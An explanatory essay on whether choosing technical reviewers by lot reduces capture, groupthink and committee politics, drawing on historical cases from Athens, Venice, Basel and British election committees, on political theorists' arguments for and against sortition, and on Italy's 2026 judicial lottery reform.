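# Choosing technical reviewers by lot: do randomly drawn panels reduce capture, groupthink and committee politics?

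## What it means to draw reviewers at random

Sortition means filling a post or a panel by random draw instead of by election or appointment. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and common-law courts still choose jurors by it. A few institutions use it to choose experts who judge other experts' work. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, randomly draws the committee that selects its leaders, and Italy and Spain have drawn the professors who decide on university promotions. Standing committees, whose appointed or elected members serve over many decisions, review most grants, papers, designs and standards. A drawn panel takes its members at random from a pool of eligible people and usually sits for one decision or one term.

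Suppose a railway needs a panel of five to accept or refuse a new signalling design, and sixty engineers are qualified to serve. Under appointment, the chief engineer names the five, so anyone who wants a particular verdict has one person to persuade. Under election, the sixty vote, and if each may vote for five names, thirty-one who vote together can fill every seat. Under rotation, nobody chooses the panel, and the engineers serve five at a time in list order. Anyone with the list knows months ahead who will judge a design submitted in March, and a supplier can lobby those five or wait for the next panel. Under a lot, five names are drawn at random, so each engineer has a one-in-twelve chance of serving, and nobody knows whom to lobby until the draw.

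The method also changes what ambitious people do to get a seat. In *Bridging the Gap*, a study of how nineteenth-century parliaments filled their committees, Cirone and Van Coppenolle point out that members have reason to invest in party loyalty where parties hand out seats. Under a pure lottery, neither loyalty nor skill improves a member's chances. They add that random draws mirror the whole body only on average. Any single draw can be unrepresentative, and with five seats it often will be.

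### Faction, capture, vote trading and groupthink

Complaints about committees tend to conflate several problems. A faction is a group of people in the pool who would vote together because they share an employer, school or alliance. If twenty of the sixty engineers work for the firm that supplies the signals, those twenty may well be a faction. A faction is a feature of the pool, and it does no harm until its members get enough seats to affect decisions.

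A review body is captured when it serves the interests of a group it is meant to judge, or of one faction. Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, uses the word more broadly, for the various ways wealthy and powerful actors bend public policy to their advantage, and separates three routes to it. The powerful can influence who gets the post, they can influence officials afterwards through their career hopes, and officials may share the blind spots of the class they come from. Drawing five names from the sixty makes the first route much harder. It does little about the second if most of the sixty hope to work for the supplier one day, and nothing about the third if they all learned signalling from the same few teachers. Bagg's answer to both is to draw ordinary citizens, who have no such career to protect, but a technical panel cannot easily do the same.

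Vote trading means supporting another member's favourite in return for support for one's own, now or later. Even two engineers from rival firms who dislike each other can do it, provided there is a second decision on which to repay the favour. A panel that judges one design and then disbands offers no second decision, at least inside the panel, whether its members were appointed or drawn by lot. A drawn panel that reviews thirty designs over a year gives its members many chances to trade votes.

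The psychologist Irving Janis described groupthink as a cohesive group's tendency to agree without testing alternatives. Honest members who owe the supplier nothing and trade no favours can still approve a bad design because nobody wants to spoil a friendly meeting. Drawing strangers by lot may loosen that cohesion, but so might asking each member for a written opinion before the discussion, which any committee can do. A railway that may give up its standing committee therefore has to know whether its problem is capture, groupthink or committee politics.

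### The steps of a draw, and who decides what

The draw itself takes a minute. People make most of the choices that shape the panel before it or after it.

Whoever sets the eligibility rule has more power over the result than anyone who comes later. Suppose the railway requires experience with the supplier's own equipment. The pool might shrink from sixty people to thirty and still include all twenty of the supplier's staff, raising their share from one-third to two-thirds. A fair draw from that pool will usually produce a panel with a majority from the supplier.

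The next step is the call for volunteers, when engineers, and whoever encourages them, decide who enters the pool. Courts largely avoid this self-selection because jury service is compulsory, but citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people drawn to advise on public policy, do not. In *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), Brett Hennig, whose Sortition Foundation recruits for such assemblies, describes a typical process in which the organisers send out 10,000 invitations, highly educated people reply far more often than others, and a second draw among those who reply corrects the skew. Sonia Bussu objects in the same discussion that some people never get the letter, and that others distrust the sender and throw it away. A second draw cannot include people who never replied. In an expert pool, the more likely problem is a firm that urges all its staff to volunteer.

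The organiser then publishes the pool, so that outsiders can challenge names and check that none are added later. Lobbyists can see the names too, but sixty names are less useful to them than five. If the method of the draw is fixed in advance and carried out in public, the organiser has no say in who is drawn.

An affiliation cap limits how many members may come from one organisation. With a cap of two, a third engineer from the supplier drops out and the next name drawn takes the seat. A stratified draw fixes the shares for set groups in advance, such as two seats for software specialists and three for everyone else. Both methods require someone to define the groups, for example by deciding whether a consultant who earns most of her income from the supplier counts as affiliated with it. An organiser who decides this after seeing the names is choosing who sits on the panel.

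The same danger arises when people decline. If the organiser picks the substitutes, those seats are filled by appointment. The organiser can avoid this by drawing a long ranked list by lot at the start and working down it, so that the only discretion left is each person's choice to decline.

Someone still has to frame the panel's question, brief its members and chair it. Bagg thinks drawn bodies are most vulnerable to influence from the people who do this. Open-ended work such as legislation takes so much preparation that members come to depend on the people who prepare them, whereas a choice between rival claims on well-defined standards gives those people less room to steer the result. Writing the railway's signalling strategy for the next twenty years is open-ended work, but accepting or refusing one signalling design is close to a choice between rival claims.

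Finally, the panel dissolves at the end of its term. If a manager can extend that term or invite the more agreeable members back, the panel will gradually become a standing committee.

### Drawing the judges, dealing out the cases, drawing the winners

Drawing a panel's members by lot changes who the reviewers are. Chance can also enter a review at other points, and people often talk about these as if they were the same reform. When a court or a conference allocates cases at random, the reviewers already hold their posts and the lot only settles which of them gets which case. Victorian Britain chose the judges for trials of electoral corruption this way, as Cirone and Van Coppenolle mention. Random allocation stops a litigant from picking a friendly judge, but the appointing authority still decides who sits on the bench, so a litigant with friends on most of the bench has little to fear from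 the lot.

Choosing reviewers by lot is different from choosing proposals by lot. Britain, Canada and New Zealand use a lottery to decide which bills from individual members their parliaments will consider, but this has no bearing on who should judge those bills.

### What earlier draws guarded against

Athens chose nearly all its routine magistrates by lot, as well as the fifty councillors whom each of its ten tribes sent to the Council of Five Hundred, but it elected its military officers. This account comes from *The Athenian Constitution*, written by Aristotle or, more probably, a member of his school. According to *Athens as a democratic precedent* (2017), the names were drawn from volunteers, who had to pass a vetting for good citizenship before they took office.

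Buchstein (2015), in *Countering the “Democracy Thesis”*, disputes the view, often held by modern enthusiasts, that the Athenian lot was the emblem of democratic equality. The ancient texts that tie the lot most closely to democracy come mainly from democracy's opponents, and oligarchies drew lots as well. On Buchstein's reading, the Greeks valued the practice because it kept the peace between men competing for office and made corruption harder. The city of Heraea stopped electing its magistrates because the electors kept choosing their own partisans. The *Rhetoric to Alexander*, a fourth-century handbook, recommends filling the less important offices, which were the majority, by lot to avoid faction, and the important ones by election.

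These statements of purpose do not show how well the draw worked. Aristotle describes one case in which it failed. Athens had once divided some of the posts filled by lot among the demes, its local districts, and the demes sold them. The city responded by drawing from the whole tribe, a much larger pool.

The Athenians took the most trouble over their juries. Each juror had a boxwood ticket with his name and a letter for his section, and on the morning of a trial he dropped it into his section's chest. An official shook the chests and drew one ticket from each. The man whose ticket was drawn hung the rest of that chest's tickets on a bar. Aristotle says this man was chosen by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might tamper with the results. Black and white dice then determined which tickets served, with one white die for every five jurors needed. Each chosen juror drew a lettered counter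 that named his court and received a staff in that court's colour, so that he could not enter another. The procedure was meant to stop anyone from filling a particular court with jurors of his choice. Once the courts were full that morning, a separate draw matched the presiding magistrates to them, which is random allocation of the second sort.

Venice had a different fear, that one family would get permanent hold of the dogeship, an office its holder kept for life. From 1268 until the Republic fell in 1797, the Venetians chose their doge by the ten rounds that Molinari (2019) sets out in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*:

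| Round | What happened | Size of the body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot from the Great Council, the assembly of nobles | 30 |
| 2 | Lot | 9 |
| 3 | The nine nominate, with seven approvals for each name | 40 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 |
| 5 | The twelve nominate, with nine approvals | 25 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 |
| 7 | The nine nominate, with seven approvals | 45 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 |
| 9 | The eleven nominate, with nine approvals | 41 |
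| 10 | The forty-one elect the doge, with at least 25 votes | 1 |

No family could have more than one member on any of these committees, a rule similar to the affiliation cap, and a nominee's relatives could not vote. The electors stayed shut in a wing of the palace, with the windows boarded over, until they had finished. Molinari reports that serious scandals were rare and came mostly in the Republic's last years, although two rival groups of noble houses, the Longhi and the Curti, often fought over the office. It is hard to say how much the lot did to prevent scandals, because the forty-one final electors were not drawn by lot. Eleven men who had been drawn chose them under a demanding majority rule, and the isolation and the ban on campaigning presumably helped too.

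In the British Isles, lawmakers worried about bribery and pressure on jurors. The Irish Parliament began *An Act for better regulating of Juries*, of 1735, by complaining of "evil-practices" in the corrupting of juries. Eighteenth-century jury laws required a clerk to write each juror's name on a slip of equal size, roll up the slips and put them in a box, from which an "indifferent person" drew twelve in open court. A sheriff still supplied the names. In 1824 Robert Peel, then Home Secretary, proposed a similar method for special jurors, in which forty-eight cards would be drawn from a box and the number then reduced by the usual procedure. According to Hansard's *Juries Empanelling Bill*, he told the Commons that the House itself balloted for election committees this way.

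Those election committees, which decided who had won disputed seats in Parliament, are the closest of the old cases to a modern review panel, because the people in the pool had a stake in the verdicts. Before 1770 most petitions went to a committee that was in effect the whole House, and the largest party used it to unseat its opponents. Harris (2020), in *Controverted elections*, reports that between 1715 and 1754 the committee never heard 70 per cent of the petitions from opposition candidates. The Grenville Act of 1770 handed each petition to a select committee of fifteen members. It was meant to keep the House from letting justice be "sacrificed to numbers", a phrase Fewster (2016) quotes in *Before and after the Grenville Act*. Ireland followed in 1772 with a draw of thirty-seven members from six boxes or glasses, according to the Ulster Historical Foundation's summary of *An Act to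 regulate the trials of controverted elections*.

By 1836 the parties were exploiting the rule that only members who turned up for the ballot could serve, and both sides whipped their supporters to attend. In Hansard's *Disputed Ejections*, the reformer Charles Buller told the House that after one such ballot a candidate's supporter in Canterbury put the committee list in his window, with each man's party marked beside his name. He said the Conservatives began celebrating before anyone had heard the case. Buller wanted to put every member's name in the box at the start of the session, present or absent, and to print the order in which they came out. Nobody could then have packed the pool on the day of the ballot.

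Buller complained about party bias, but his larger complaint was that the members knew little law and that no committee considered itself bound by earlier committees' decisions. One committee ruled that a small bet on the result disqualified a voter, another ruled that it did not, and the two rulings seated a father and unseated his son. Buller was pressing for reform and had picked his examples, but the Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that he could add more of his own. Even so, Buller called the move from the whole House to these small committees a great improvement.

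The French Third Republic combined drawing lots with election. Each year the deputies were divided by lot into eleven groups, and each group chose three of its members for the thirty-three-seat budget committee and then broke up. The lot determined which deputies chose together, but a deputy still had to persuade colleagues to pick him. Cirone and Van Coppenolle, who studied deputies from 1877 to 1914, found that younger, centrist and middle-class men did better under this arrangement, at the expense of wealthy elites. In 1910 the more cohesive parties backed a reform that gave them control of the seats, and afterwards they favoured elites again, along with their own loyal members. The parties were also growing stronger in those years, so ending the lot may not explain all of that change.

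## The case for drawing reviewers by lot

Most recent advocates of sortition have had parliaments and juries in mind. Applied to a review panel, their reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody picks the panel, so nobody can fill it with allies.
2. Nobody knows beforehand who will serve, so there is nobody to court.
3. The members will not sit together again, so they have less to trade.
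4. A random sample mirrors the pool, whereas elections and appointments favour its most ambitious members.

A railway could accept some of these and reject others, and the theorists disagree about which one matters most.

### The blind break

In *Sorting Out Sortition* (2009), the political theorist Oliver Dowlen argues that the essential feature of a lot is its "arationality", meaning that the draw takes no account of reasons, good or bad. People reason before the draw, when they decide who is eligible, and after it, when the panel gets to work. *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 1* (2013), a sceptical commentary on this school of thought, gives the usual name for the step in between, the "blind break". Since nobody can influence this step, nobody can manipulate the choice of officers for private or partisan ends. Dowlen thinks the lot's other benefits, including a public belief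 that the system is impartial, derive from this protection.

The political scientist Peter Stone reaches a similar view. He argues that any procedure that lets good reasons affect a choice also lets in bad ones. A chief engineer who picks five reviewers can favour the most competent, but he can also favour people who owe him something. A lottery excludes both considerations. On Stone's account, which Bagg adopts, a lottery is worth using when excluding the bad reasons does more good than excluding the good ones does harm. A railway with an honest chief engineer who knows the staff well would probably get a worse panel from a draw. A draw does less harm if the sixty people in the pool are about equally competent, so an organiser can reduce the harm by vetting the pool strictly beforehand, although bad reasons can also affect the vetting.

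Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone (2013), in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, separate strong uses of a lottery, which depend on its blindness, from weak ones, which do not. A railway that draws names because it is a quick way to share out a chore is using the lottery weakly. Stone counts drawing a representative sample as a strong use, while Dowlen counts it as a weak one. Dowlen's view seems more convincing for a small panel, because an organiser can pick by hand five reviewers who roughly match the pool in employer and specialism. However, an organiser who picks by hand cannot show the losing side that no other motive affected the choice.

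According to Democratic Audit's *Heads or Tails?* (2016), Dowlen accepts that a blind draw is unpredictable and occasionally selects an unworthy office-holder, because he prefers this to the deep divisions that voting produces. That trade-off may suit a city torn by factions, but a railway has to consider how often it can tolerate a reviewer who is a poor judge of signalling.

### Guerrero's parliament and Bagg's jury

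*Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise* (Lever, 2023) summarises and then criticises the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's case for choosing legislators by lot. Guerrero argues that voters know too little about policy to judge what their representatives do, so they cannot hold them to account. In his view, officials whom nobody watches fall under the influence of the groups they should be regulating, and the result is "epistemic disaster". He would replace elected parliaments with single-issue legislatures of randomly chosen citizens, who would hear experts, decide and rotate out.

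This reasoning fits elected review committees better than appointed ones. Most members of a professional society probably pay little attention to what its elected standards committee does, which makes it easier for firms that do pay attention to influence it. An appointed committee answers to someone who can read its decisions and dismiss its members. If a supplier captures it, the more likely explanation is that the supplier has influence over whoever makes the appointments.

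Lever objects that a lottery makes accountability worse, because citizens cannot vote out people they never chose. The same objection applies to a drawn panel that dissolves after its verdict. She also argues that randomly chosen representatives have authority only as a group, as a sample of everyone else, so a split vote weakens that authority. A supplier who loses by three votes to two can plausibly say that another draw might have gone the other way.

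Bagg agrees with much of Guerrero's diagnosis but rejects the parliament he proposes. He thinks only random selection can fully block the first of the three routes to capture, influence over who gets the post, because private interests can sway elections as well as appointments.

The second route is career pressure, which seldom involves bribery. A regulator may go easy on an industry in the hope of a well-paid job there, and an official who wants promotion may do favours for influential people. Citizens who serve for two weeks and then return to their own jobs can't be influenced this way. Someone can still bribe or threaten them, but Bagg considers those methods much easier to police, and courts already protect jurors through measures such as anonymity and monitoring after the trial.

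The third route requires no wrongdoing. Career officials of every background pick up the same habits, including respect for expert opinion and attention to what each party has at stake. Bagg grants that these habits mostly serve the public. But they do harm when the experts all share a mistaken view, and ordinary people's political naivety then becomes an advantage.

Bagg objects to a legislature chosen by lot because he thinks even the most gifted members would need years to learn the work. Money and attention spent on one law are not available for another, so legislators have to weigh priorities across the whole of government. The obvious remedies all have drawbacks. Long terms would give members time to learn, but also time to form factions, build careers and absorb the outlook of the people around them, while short terms would leave them dependent on the staff who brief them. Members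 of Guerrero's single-issue bodies would need less training, but somebody behind the scenes would have to decide how much each issue matters. If a drawn chamber sat beside an elected one, its members would probably line up with the existing parties. Bagg considers this an improvement, since parties at least fight over the agenda in public.

He proposes citizen oversight juries instead. The state would select people at random and require them to serve for a few days or weeks. They would answer only yes or no to whether the officials who made a ruling had favoured a private interest at the expense of a defined public one. Advocates for each side would supply most of the information, so the jurors would know which interest each speaker represented. The burden of proof would vary. Challengers of a defence contract might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the contractor manipulated the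 decision, while challengers of a big merger might have to show only harm to the public interest. A jury that found capture could overturn the ruling or send it for further review.

Bagg relies on people's ability to recognise a bad outcome without knowing the best one. People can see that an auction of broadcasting rights should not involve bribes to the auctioneer, even if they don't know which design would earn the state the most. He takes most seriously the worry that another body with a veto would protect the status quo. He proposes the juries as an experiment, to work alongside judges and expert panels, and gives no results from testing them.

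### Is a technical review a task of this kind?

A panel reviewing a signalling design can answer yes or no against an existing safety standard. Its members already know the subject, so they need much less of the briefing that worries Bagg. The supplier argues for its design, but usually nobody has the job of arguing against it, so the reviewers must find the faults themselves or trust a staff engineer's summary. The railway could pay someone to argue against the design in front of the panel.

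Grant panels fit less well because they have to set priorities under a fixed budget, which is a large part of what makes legislation too open-ended for Bagg's jurors. With thirty proposals and money for six, reviewers may have to weigh a safe study of rail wear against a speculative one on driver fatigue. Promotion committees have a different problem when the criterion is a phrase like "excellence in research", because each member has to decide what it means. Writing a technical standard is open-ended throughout.

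An organiser can sometimes make a large task more manageable for a panel chosen by lot. Delannoi and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen committee responsible for setting electoral boundaries could commission several plans and choose one instead of drawing the map itself. Similarly, a standards body could leave the drafting to the engineers who want to do it and ask a randomly chosen panel whether the draft meets a published list of requirements. The people who write the list would have a good deal of power, so they would need oversight too.

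Bagg asks for a well-bounded task and jurors with no career at stake. Most technical panels cannot meet the second condition, even when their task is well bounded.

### The lot inside organisations

The economist Bruno Frey, the management scholar Margit Osterloh and the sociologist Katja Rost have extended the idea beyond politics. Frey and Steiner (2014), in *God does not play dice, but people should*, proposed random selection for science and society as well as government, partly because it leaves fewer opportunities for bribery. Osterloh and Frey (2019), in *Dealing With Randomness*, recommended it to managers under the name "Controlled Random Decisions" and insisted on careful pre-selection. In what the group calls a qualified lot, someone shortlists candidates on merit, and the choice among them is then random. Frey, Osterloh and Rost (2021), in *Die Rationalität des qualifizierten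 Losverfahrens*, argued for this method before a Swiss vote on using it to choose the country's top judges.

Osterloh (2017), in *Würfelt Gott?*, applied the idea to research, where she believes expert judgement is less reliable than its reputation suggests. Reviewers' verdicts on the same work correlate at between 0.09 and 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement, and with later citations at only 0.25 to 0.37. She also cites a 1977 finding that reviewers saw methodological errors in 72 per cent of papers that contradicted the mainstream and in 25 per cent of those that agreed with it. She thinks partly random choice spreads risk as an investor's portfolio does, gives new ideas a better chance and makes nepotism harder.

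Osterloh wants to award grants and posts by lot, from a shortlist that the same standing committee could still draw up. Her figures are still relevant to choosing reviewers. If competent reviewers often disagree, whoever chooses them has a large influence on the verdict, which is a reason to take that choice away from interested parties. Drawing reviewers by lot would not make them agree more often. The applicant's result would still depend on who reviewed the work, but nobody could arrange who that was.

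Berger, Osterloh, Rost and colleagues, in an abstract reproduced in *Are there measurable benefits in using a lottery to select leaders?* (2020), report that partly random selection significantly reduced hubris among group leaders in the laboratory. Reviewers who know they were chosen by luck might be similarly modest, but the effect may fade once they hold real office. Lever points to France's citizens' convention on climate, where some members opposed a referendum on their proposals because they thought the general public would be less "enlightened" than they had become.

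### What the lot did in Basel

The group's main historical case is Basel. According to Osterloh, the city's university chose professors by lot in the eighteenth century, the closest example in this history to technical appointments. But Rost's statistical studies with Malte Doehne and with Jonas Geweke cover political offices, so they don't measure how the lot affected the university's professorships.

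Basel's politics clearly had the problems that drawing by lot is supposed to solve. Councillors generally sat for life and mostly elected their new colleagues themselves, by open vote. Geweke and Rost (2025), in *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development*, report that by 1666 one family, the Burckhardts, held three of the four most important positions. In 1688 the city made the vote secret and excluded a third of the electors at random before each election. This was the Basel reform most like a drawn panel, because chance decided who would do the choosing, but often it only made corruption more expensive.

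Drawing lots can make bribery more expensive. A candidate who bribed electors before the draw could expect it to eliminate one in three of them, so each vote he got cost 1.5 times as much. If a railway draws five reviewers from a pool of sixty, a supplier who pays bribes before the draw can expect to waste eleven out of twelve, so each bribed reviewer on the panel costs twelve times as much. In both cases, the extra cost disappears if the buyer can wait until after the draw.

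In 1718 Basel went further, excluding between half and two-thirds of the voters by lot before each election and dividing the rest, again by lot, into three groups. Each group named a candidate, and the city drew the winner from the three by lot. In 1740 the city raised the number of groups and candidates to six.

Geweke and Rost compared Basel with Zurich, a similar city with similar complaints that never adopted the lot. Using records of 1,202 politicians, they measured how far a few families dominated the councils, then compared how this changed in the two cities after Basel's reform. Seats in Basel became more evenly spread, and merchants gained ground on rentiers, who lived off investments and property. The reform was also associated with more trade and more spending on infrastructure. However, the pressures that led Basel to adopt the lot could have weakened the families' hold without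 it. Basel's clergy supported reform while Zurich's backed the government, and an uprising in 1690–91 had already won Basel's larger council the power to make laws.

Geweke and Rost define a family by its surname, which misses ties through marriage. Doehne and Rost (2026), in *Qualified lotteries can neutralize conflicts of interest in the appointment of individuals*, include those ties, using data on 22,017 male citizens and the families they married into. They looked at three advantages in reaching entry-level office: being born into the right family, marrying into one and being embedded among several. These ties predicted appointments increasingly well as the body of citizens grew, but stopped predicting them under the qualified lot.

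The studies make a fairly strong case that selection by lot can weaken or break the link between family and office. The rules of 1718 used lots to pick both the choosers and the winner, so the studies cannot separate the effects of the two draws. The disappointing results of 1688 suggest that the final draw made the difference, though the later rules also excluded more voters. Basel's families also had time to adapt. *Marriage as a resource* (Armandola, Doehne and Rost, 2026) uses 14,841 marriages to trace how the elite adjusted its marriage strategies as the institutions changed.

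### From citizens to specialists

The first premise holds best when the pool is made up of specialists, since a fair draw from sixty people is as random as one from six million. Forming the pool is harder, though. A clerk can check a register to see whether someone is an adult citizen, but deciding who counts as a competent signalling engineer takes judgement, and the people most able to judge are the engineers' own teachers, colleagues and rivals.

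The second premise weakens as the pool shrinks. A supplier can easily entertain a pool of sixty engineers at a trade fair, which no company could do with a whole electorate. Once the draw is made, it is also no longer uncertain who will serve. Delannoi and colleagues say that to be protected from bribes and threats, members must take office immediately, and organisers must either sequester them or control access to them. That is practical for a three-day trial, but reviewers who spend two months on a design at their own desks will still meet people who know the applicant.

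The third premise holds in a narrow form. Suppose the railway judges twelve designs a year and draws a fresh panel of five from the sixty engineers each time. Any two particular engineers will share a panel about once in fifteen years, so a promise to return a favour on the next panel is worth very little. But each engineer will serve about once a year, and between panels may be submitting designs, hiring staff or writing references. Unlike jurors, who will probably never need anything from one another after the trial, engineers who have served together have plenty of other chances to return favours.

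Many panel members will already know one another. If one in five pairs of reviewers in the pool has worked together, a randomly drawn panel of five, which has ten pairs, will contain two pairs of former colleagues on average. A jury drawn from a large city will usually contain none.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Delannoi and colleagues say that a randomly drawn body should ideally have several hundred members to reliably mirror its population, and they doubt that anyone can defend even a twelve-person jury as representative. Relying on volunteers makes a panel less representative still. Lever reports that, on average, 15 per cent of people are willing to serve on randomly selected advisory bodies, and just under 4 per cent on the larger assemblies. If service is optional, the ambitious engineers whom the lot was meant to hold back may be the most likely to volunteer.

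Even a perfectly representative panel would reflect the profession's shared errors as well as its disagreements. If fifty of the sixty engineers trained in the same method, most panels will have four or five members who trust it. A chief engineer who worried about that could appoint a known dissenter, but a pure lottery doesn't allow this. Reserving seats for particular groups helps only if the groups differ in their views of the method. Lever makes this point about citizens' assemblies, where nobody can infer a woman's opinions from the fact that she is a woman. Two software specialists may likewise agree with everyone else about the method.

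The railway could loosen these ties by adding engineers from abroad or from neighbouring fields to the pool. The newcomers would owe less to the supplier and to one another, but would tend to know less about the equipment.

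## Two cases against relying on a draw

People who defend standing committees start with the time outsiders need to learn a field. An engineer new to railway signalling, for example, has to learn how the signals work before she can judge a new design. Other critics doubt that it matters much whether reviewers are drawn or appointed, because a reviewer faces the same rewards and threats however she got her seat.

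### What a standing committee keeps

If the supplier resubmits a design that the railway refused four years ago, with a new name and rearranged drawings, a committee member who sat through the first review will probably recognise it. Five engineers newly chosen by lot will recognise it only if somebody, usually on the railway's staff, finds the old file. Long-serving members also learn things that nobody writes down, such as which of the supplier's test results deserve a second look.

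Applicants gain from continuity too. If the committee demanded a backup power supply in March, a designer can expect it to demand one in September. Successive drawn panels may disagree about this in good faith, as the Commons election committees disagreed about whether a small bet disqualified a voter. A designer who knows this might resubmit a refused design unchanged and hope for a more lenient panel.

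The chief engineer can also decline to reappoint a member who keeps approving faulty designs. Faults in a signalling design may take years to show, and by then a drawn panel will have disbanded.

A railway could get some of this without a standing committee by publishing each decision with its reasons and requiring later panels to explain any departure from them. Written reasons don't replace experience, though, and how much of it a draw loses depends on how evenly experience is spread across the pool. A standing committee also has drawbacks, since it can be consistently wrong and its members remember past favours as well as past decisions.

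### Capture after the draw

Landa and Pevnick, in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, see no clear reason to think that choosing legislators by lot would protect against capture better than elections do, though advocates usually present the lot as a protection against it. They also see some reasons to fear it would do worse. They set aside the usual worry about ordinary citizens' competence and base their argument on the rewards and penalties that people in power can expect.

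An elected legislator who sells favours to an industry risks losing the next election, but one chosen by lot will leave at the end of her term whatever she does. If a trade association becomes known for giving good jobs to former legislators who helped it, the people drawn next year will have heard about it, so nobody needs to propose a bribe. Landa and Pevnick think that pleasing such a group may be the best way for a legislator to profit from being drawn.

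Landa and Pevnick doubt the obvious defences. Relying on civic duty means expecting people to turn down large rewards when no single refusal will keep the norm alive. Many historical systems punished office-holders who abused their posts, but the threat of punishment discourages people from serving, and those who still agree may be bolder or fonder of fame than those who decline. Compulsory service would largely solve that problem, but they think it would restrict freedom too much. Choosing members who resemble the population doesn't help enough either, because once in office they share interests that nobody outside has, such as their own salaries and pensions.

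Landa and Pevnick, like Bagg, see no good length for a term. Owen and Smith, two advocates of sortition, propose rapid rotation to keep lobbyists away, but Landa and Pevnick answer that permanent officials could then delay an unwelcome decision until a new group arrives. Limiting the body's powers makes it less worth capturing, but also less useful. John McCormick, for example, would let a chamber chosen by lot veto one piece of legislation in its one-year term, but a legislature could get round this by splitting its programme into many small bills.

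Landa and Pevnick argue that elections give legislators two incentives. A legislator's vote counts for much more than a citizen's, so she has a reason to study the question, and because she wants to keep her seat, she has a reason to use what she learns for her constituents. Legislators chosen by lot would have the same power but no seat to protect. Landa and Pevnick admit that the comparison is mainly theoretical, since no state governs itself by lot. Advisory citizens' assemblies have a good record, but this doesn't reassure Landa and Pevnick, because lobbyists have little to gain from influencing an assembly that only advises.

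Landa and Pevnick quote Guerrero's answer to part of this. Guerrero argues that advertisers can easily make voters like a candidate, but can't tell people who might be selected by lot how to legislate in much detail, because those people won't have followed most issues closely. Landa and Pevnick reply that rich groups would promote whole ideologies instead. Guerrero's answer is weaker still for a pool of engineers, because a supplier can teach the whole pool its preferred method through training courses and the trade press.

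Bagg concedes more in the panel discussion published by Hennig and colleagues, where he says that powerful groups might find randomly chosen citizens easier to influence than politicians, because the citizens have no ties to larger social interests. But he points out that even a sample too small to be representative can obstruct some methods of influence.

The argument about re-election only partly fits review panels, because it assumes that officials badly want to keep their posts. An engineer who reviews designs unpaid, on top of her own job, may be glad to lose the seat. Reappointment also rewards members for doing what the person who appoints them wants, so if the supplier has influence over the chief engineer, members who refuse its designs won't keep their seats for long. If the chief engineer is honest and the seats bring prestige or a fee, the railway does lose a useful check by drawing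 lots.

The warning about permanent staff applies better to technical review. If a drawn panel asks for more tests and is due to dissolve in June, a staff engineer who dislikes the request can delay the tests until then.

Landa and Pevnick do support drawn bodies that advise. A random sample of citizens who have studied an issue can give voters evidence about whether their representatives are serving them well. They would rather voters did not treat this advice as final, because if everyone followed it, capturing the body would be as worthwhile as capturing a legislature. A railway could copy this by asking a drawn panel to publish an opinion and requiring its standing committee to answer it.

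### Why anyone should accept the verdict

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that in a legislature drawn by lot, a tiny group would think and decide for everyone else, who would have no formal way to hold it to account or shape its agenda. She calls this "blind deference" and considers it undemocratic. Her objection would stand even if nobody ever corrupted the members.

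She also thinks it would fail in practice. A vaccination law achieves little unless people get vaccinated, and a climate policy that requires sacrifices needs people to believe the sacrifices are fair. The members of an assembly may convince one another without convincing anyone outside it.

Bodies that write voluntary technical standards face the same difficulty. If five engineers chosen by lot approve a standard over the objections of the firms meant to follow it, those firms may ignore it. A railway reviewing a signalling design needs less cooperation because it can refuse to buy the design.

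Lafont makes the same objection to rule by experts or by an elite, so it applies equally to a standing committee of appointed experts that decides behind closed doors. She supports citizens' assemblies that help the rest of the public form its own opinion.

An advocate of sortition could answer that elections are undemocratic too. Hennig, who spoke before Lafont, said he founded the Sortition Foundation partly because he saw something aristocratic in elections and thought governments didn't resemble their people. He also considers the informed discussion after a draw at least as important as the draw itself. The discussion may give the verdict some authority with people who can read it, but it doesn't let them change the verdict.

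Lever credits Lafont with the objection about split votes. Criminal courts partly answer it by presuming innocence and requiring more than a bare majority to convict. Until 1967 a conviction in England and Wales required a unanimous jury, and judges may now accept ten jurors out of twelve if the jury cannot reach a unanimous verdict. A railway could likewise refuse a design by default and approve it only if four of the five reviewers vote in favour.

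### Italy's attempt to break its judicial factions

In 2026 Italians voted on whether to choose by lot the people who govern their judges and prosecutors. The High Council of the Judiciary (CSM) oversees the appointment and promotion of both groups, whom Italians call magistrates. Magistrates elect most of its members, and organised factions, the *correnti*, compete for the seats.

According to Reuters' *Meloni bets on a lottery to curb Italy's judicial clans* (2026), wiretaps in 2019 exposed late-night meetings where Luca Palamara, a former council member, met politicians and senior judicial figures. They discussed how to steer appointments, especially to the most coveted prosecutors' posts. The magistracy expelled Palamara.

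Parliament had already tried many times to weaken the factions by changing the voting rules. Zei (2025), in *La ratio del sorteggio e il modello di autogoverno della magistratura*, counts eight changes to the electoral system since 1958. A 1990 law grouped districts into constituencies at random instead of by territory, which probably helped the slates with the best national organisation. In 2002 Parliament replaced lists with individual candidates, who needed only twenty-five signatures, but the constituencies were so large that candidates still needed the backing of a big group. There were barely more candidates than seats, which a later government bill blamed on deals the groups had made beforehand.

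In Zei's view, a draw makes existing alliances irrelevant at the moment of selection but does not make the resulting body impartial. She thinks drawing lots among election winners would defeat the purpose, presumably because factions would decide who won the election. In 2020 a justice minister proposed drawing lots only for the council's internal committees. The next minister dropped the idea, mainly because a draw could easily give one school of thought control of such small bodies.

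Giorgia Meloni's government went much further. The constitutional change that Parliament approved in October 2025 would have split the council in two, one for judges and one for prosecutors. Two-thirds of each council's drawn members would have been magistrates, and the rest would have come from a list of law professors and experienced lawyers compiled by Parliament. Twelve of the fifteen members of a new disciplinary court would also have been drawn by lot.

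Meloni argued that members chosen by lot would not have to "say thank you to anyone". Palamara also campaigned for the reform, which infuriated many of his former colleagues. He said it would stop the factions from deciding in advance who sat on the council. When critics said they feared unqualified members, he replied that magistrates have all passed a highly competitive examination and already hand down life sentences.

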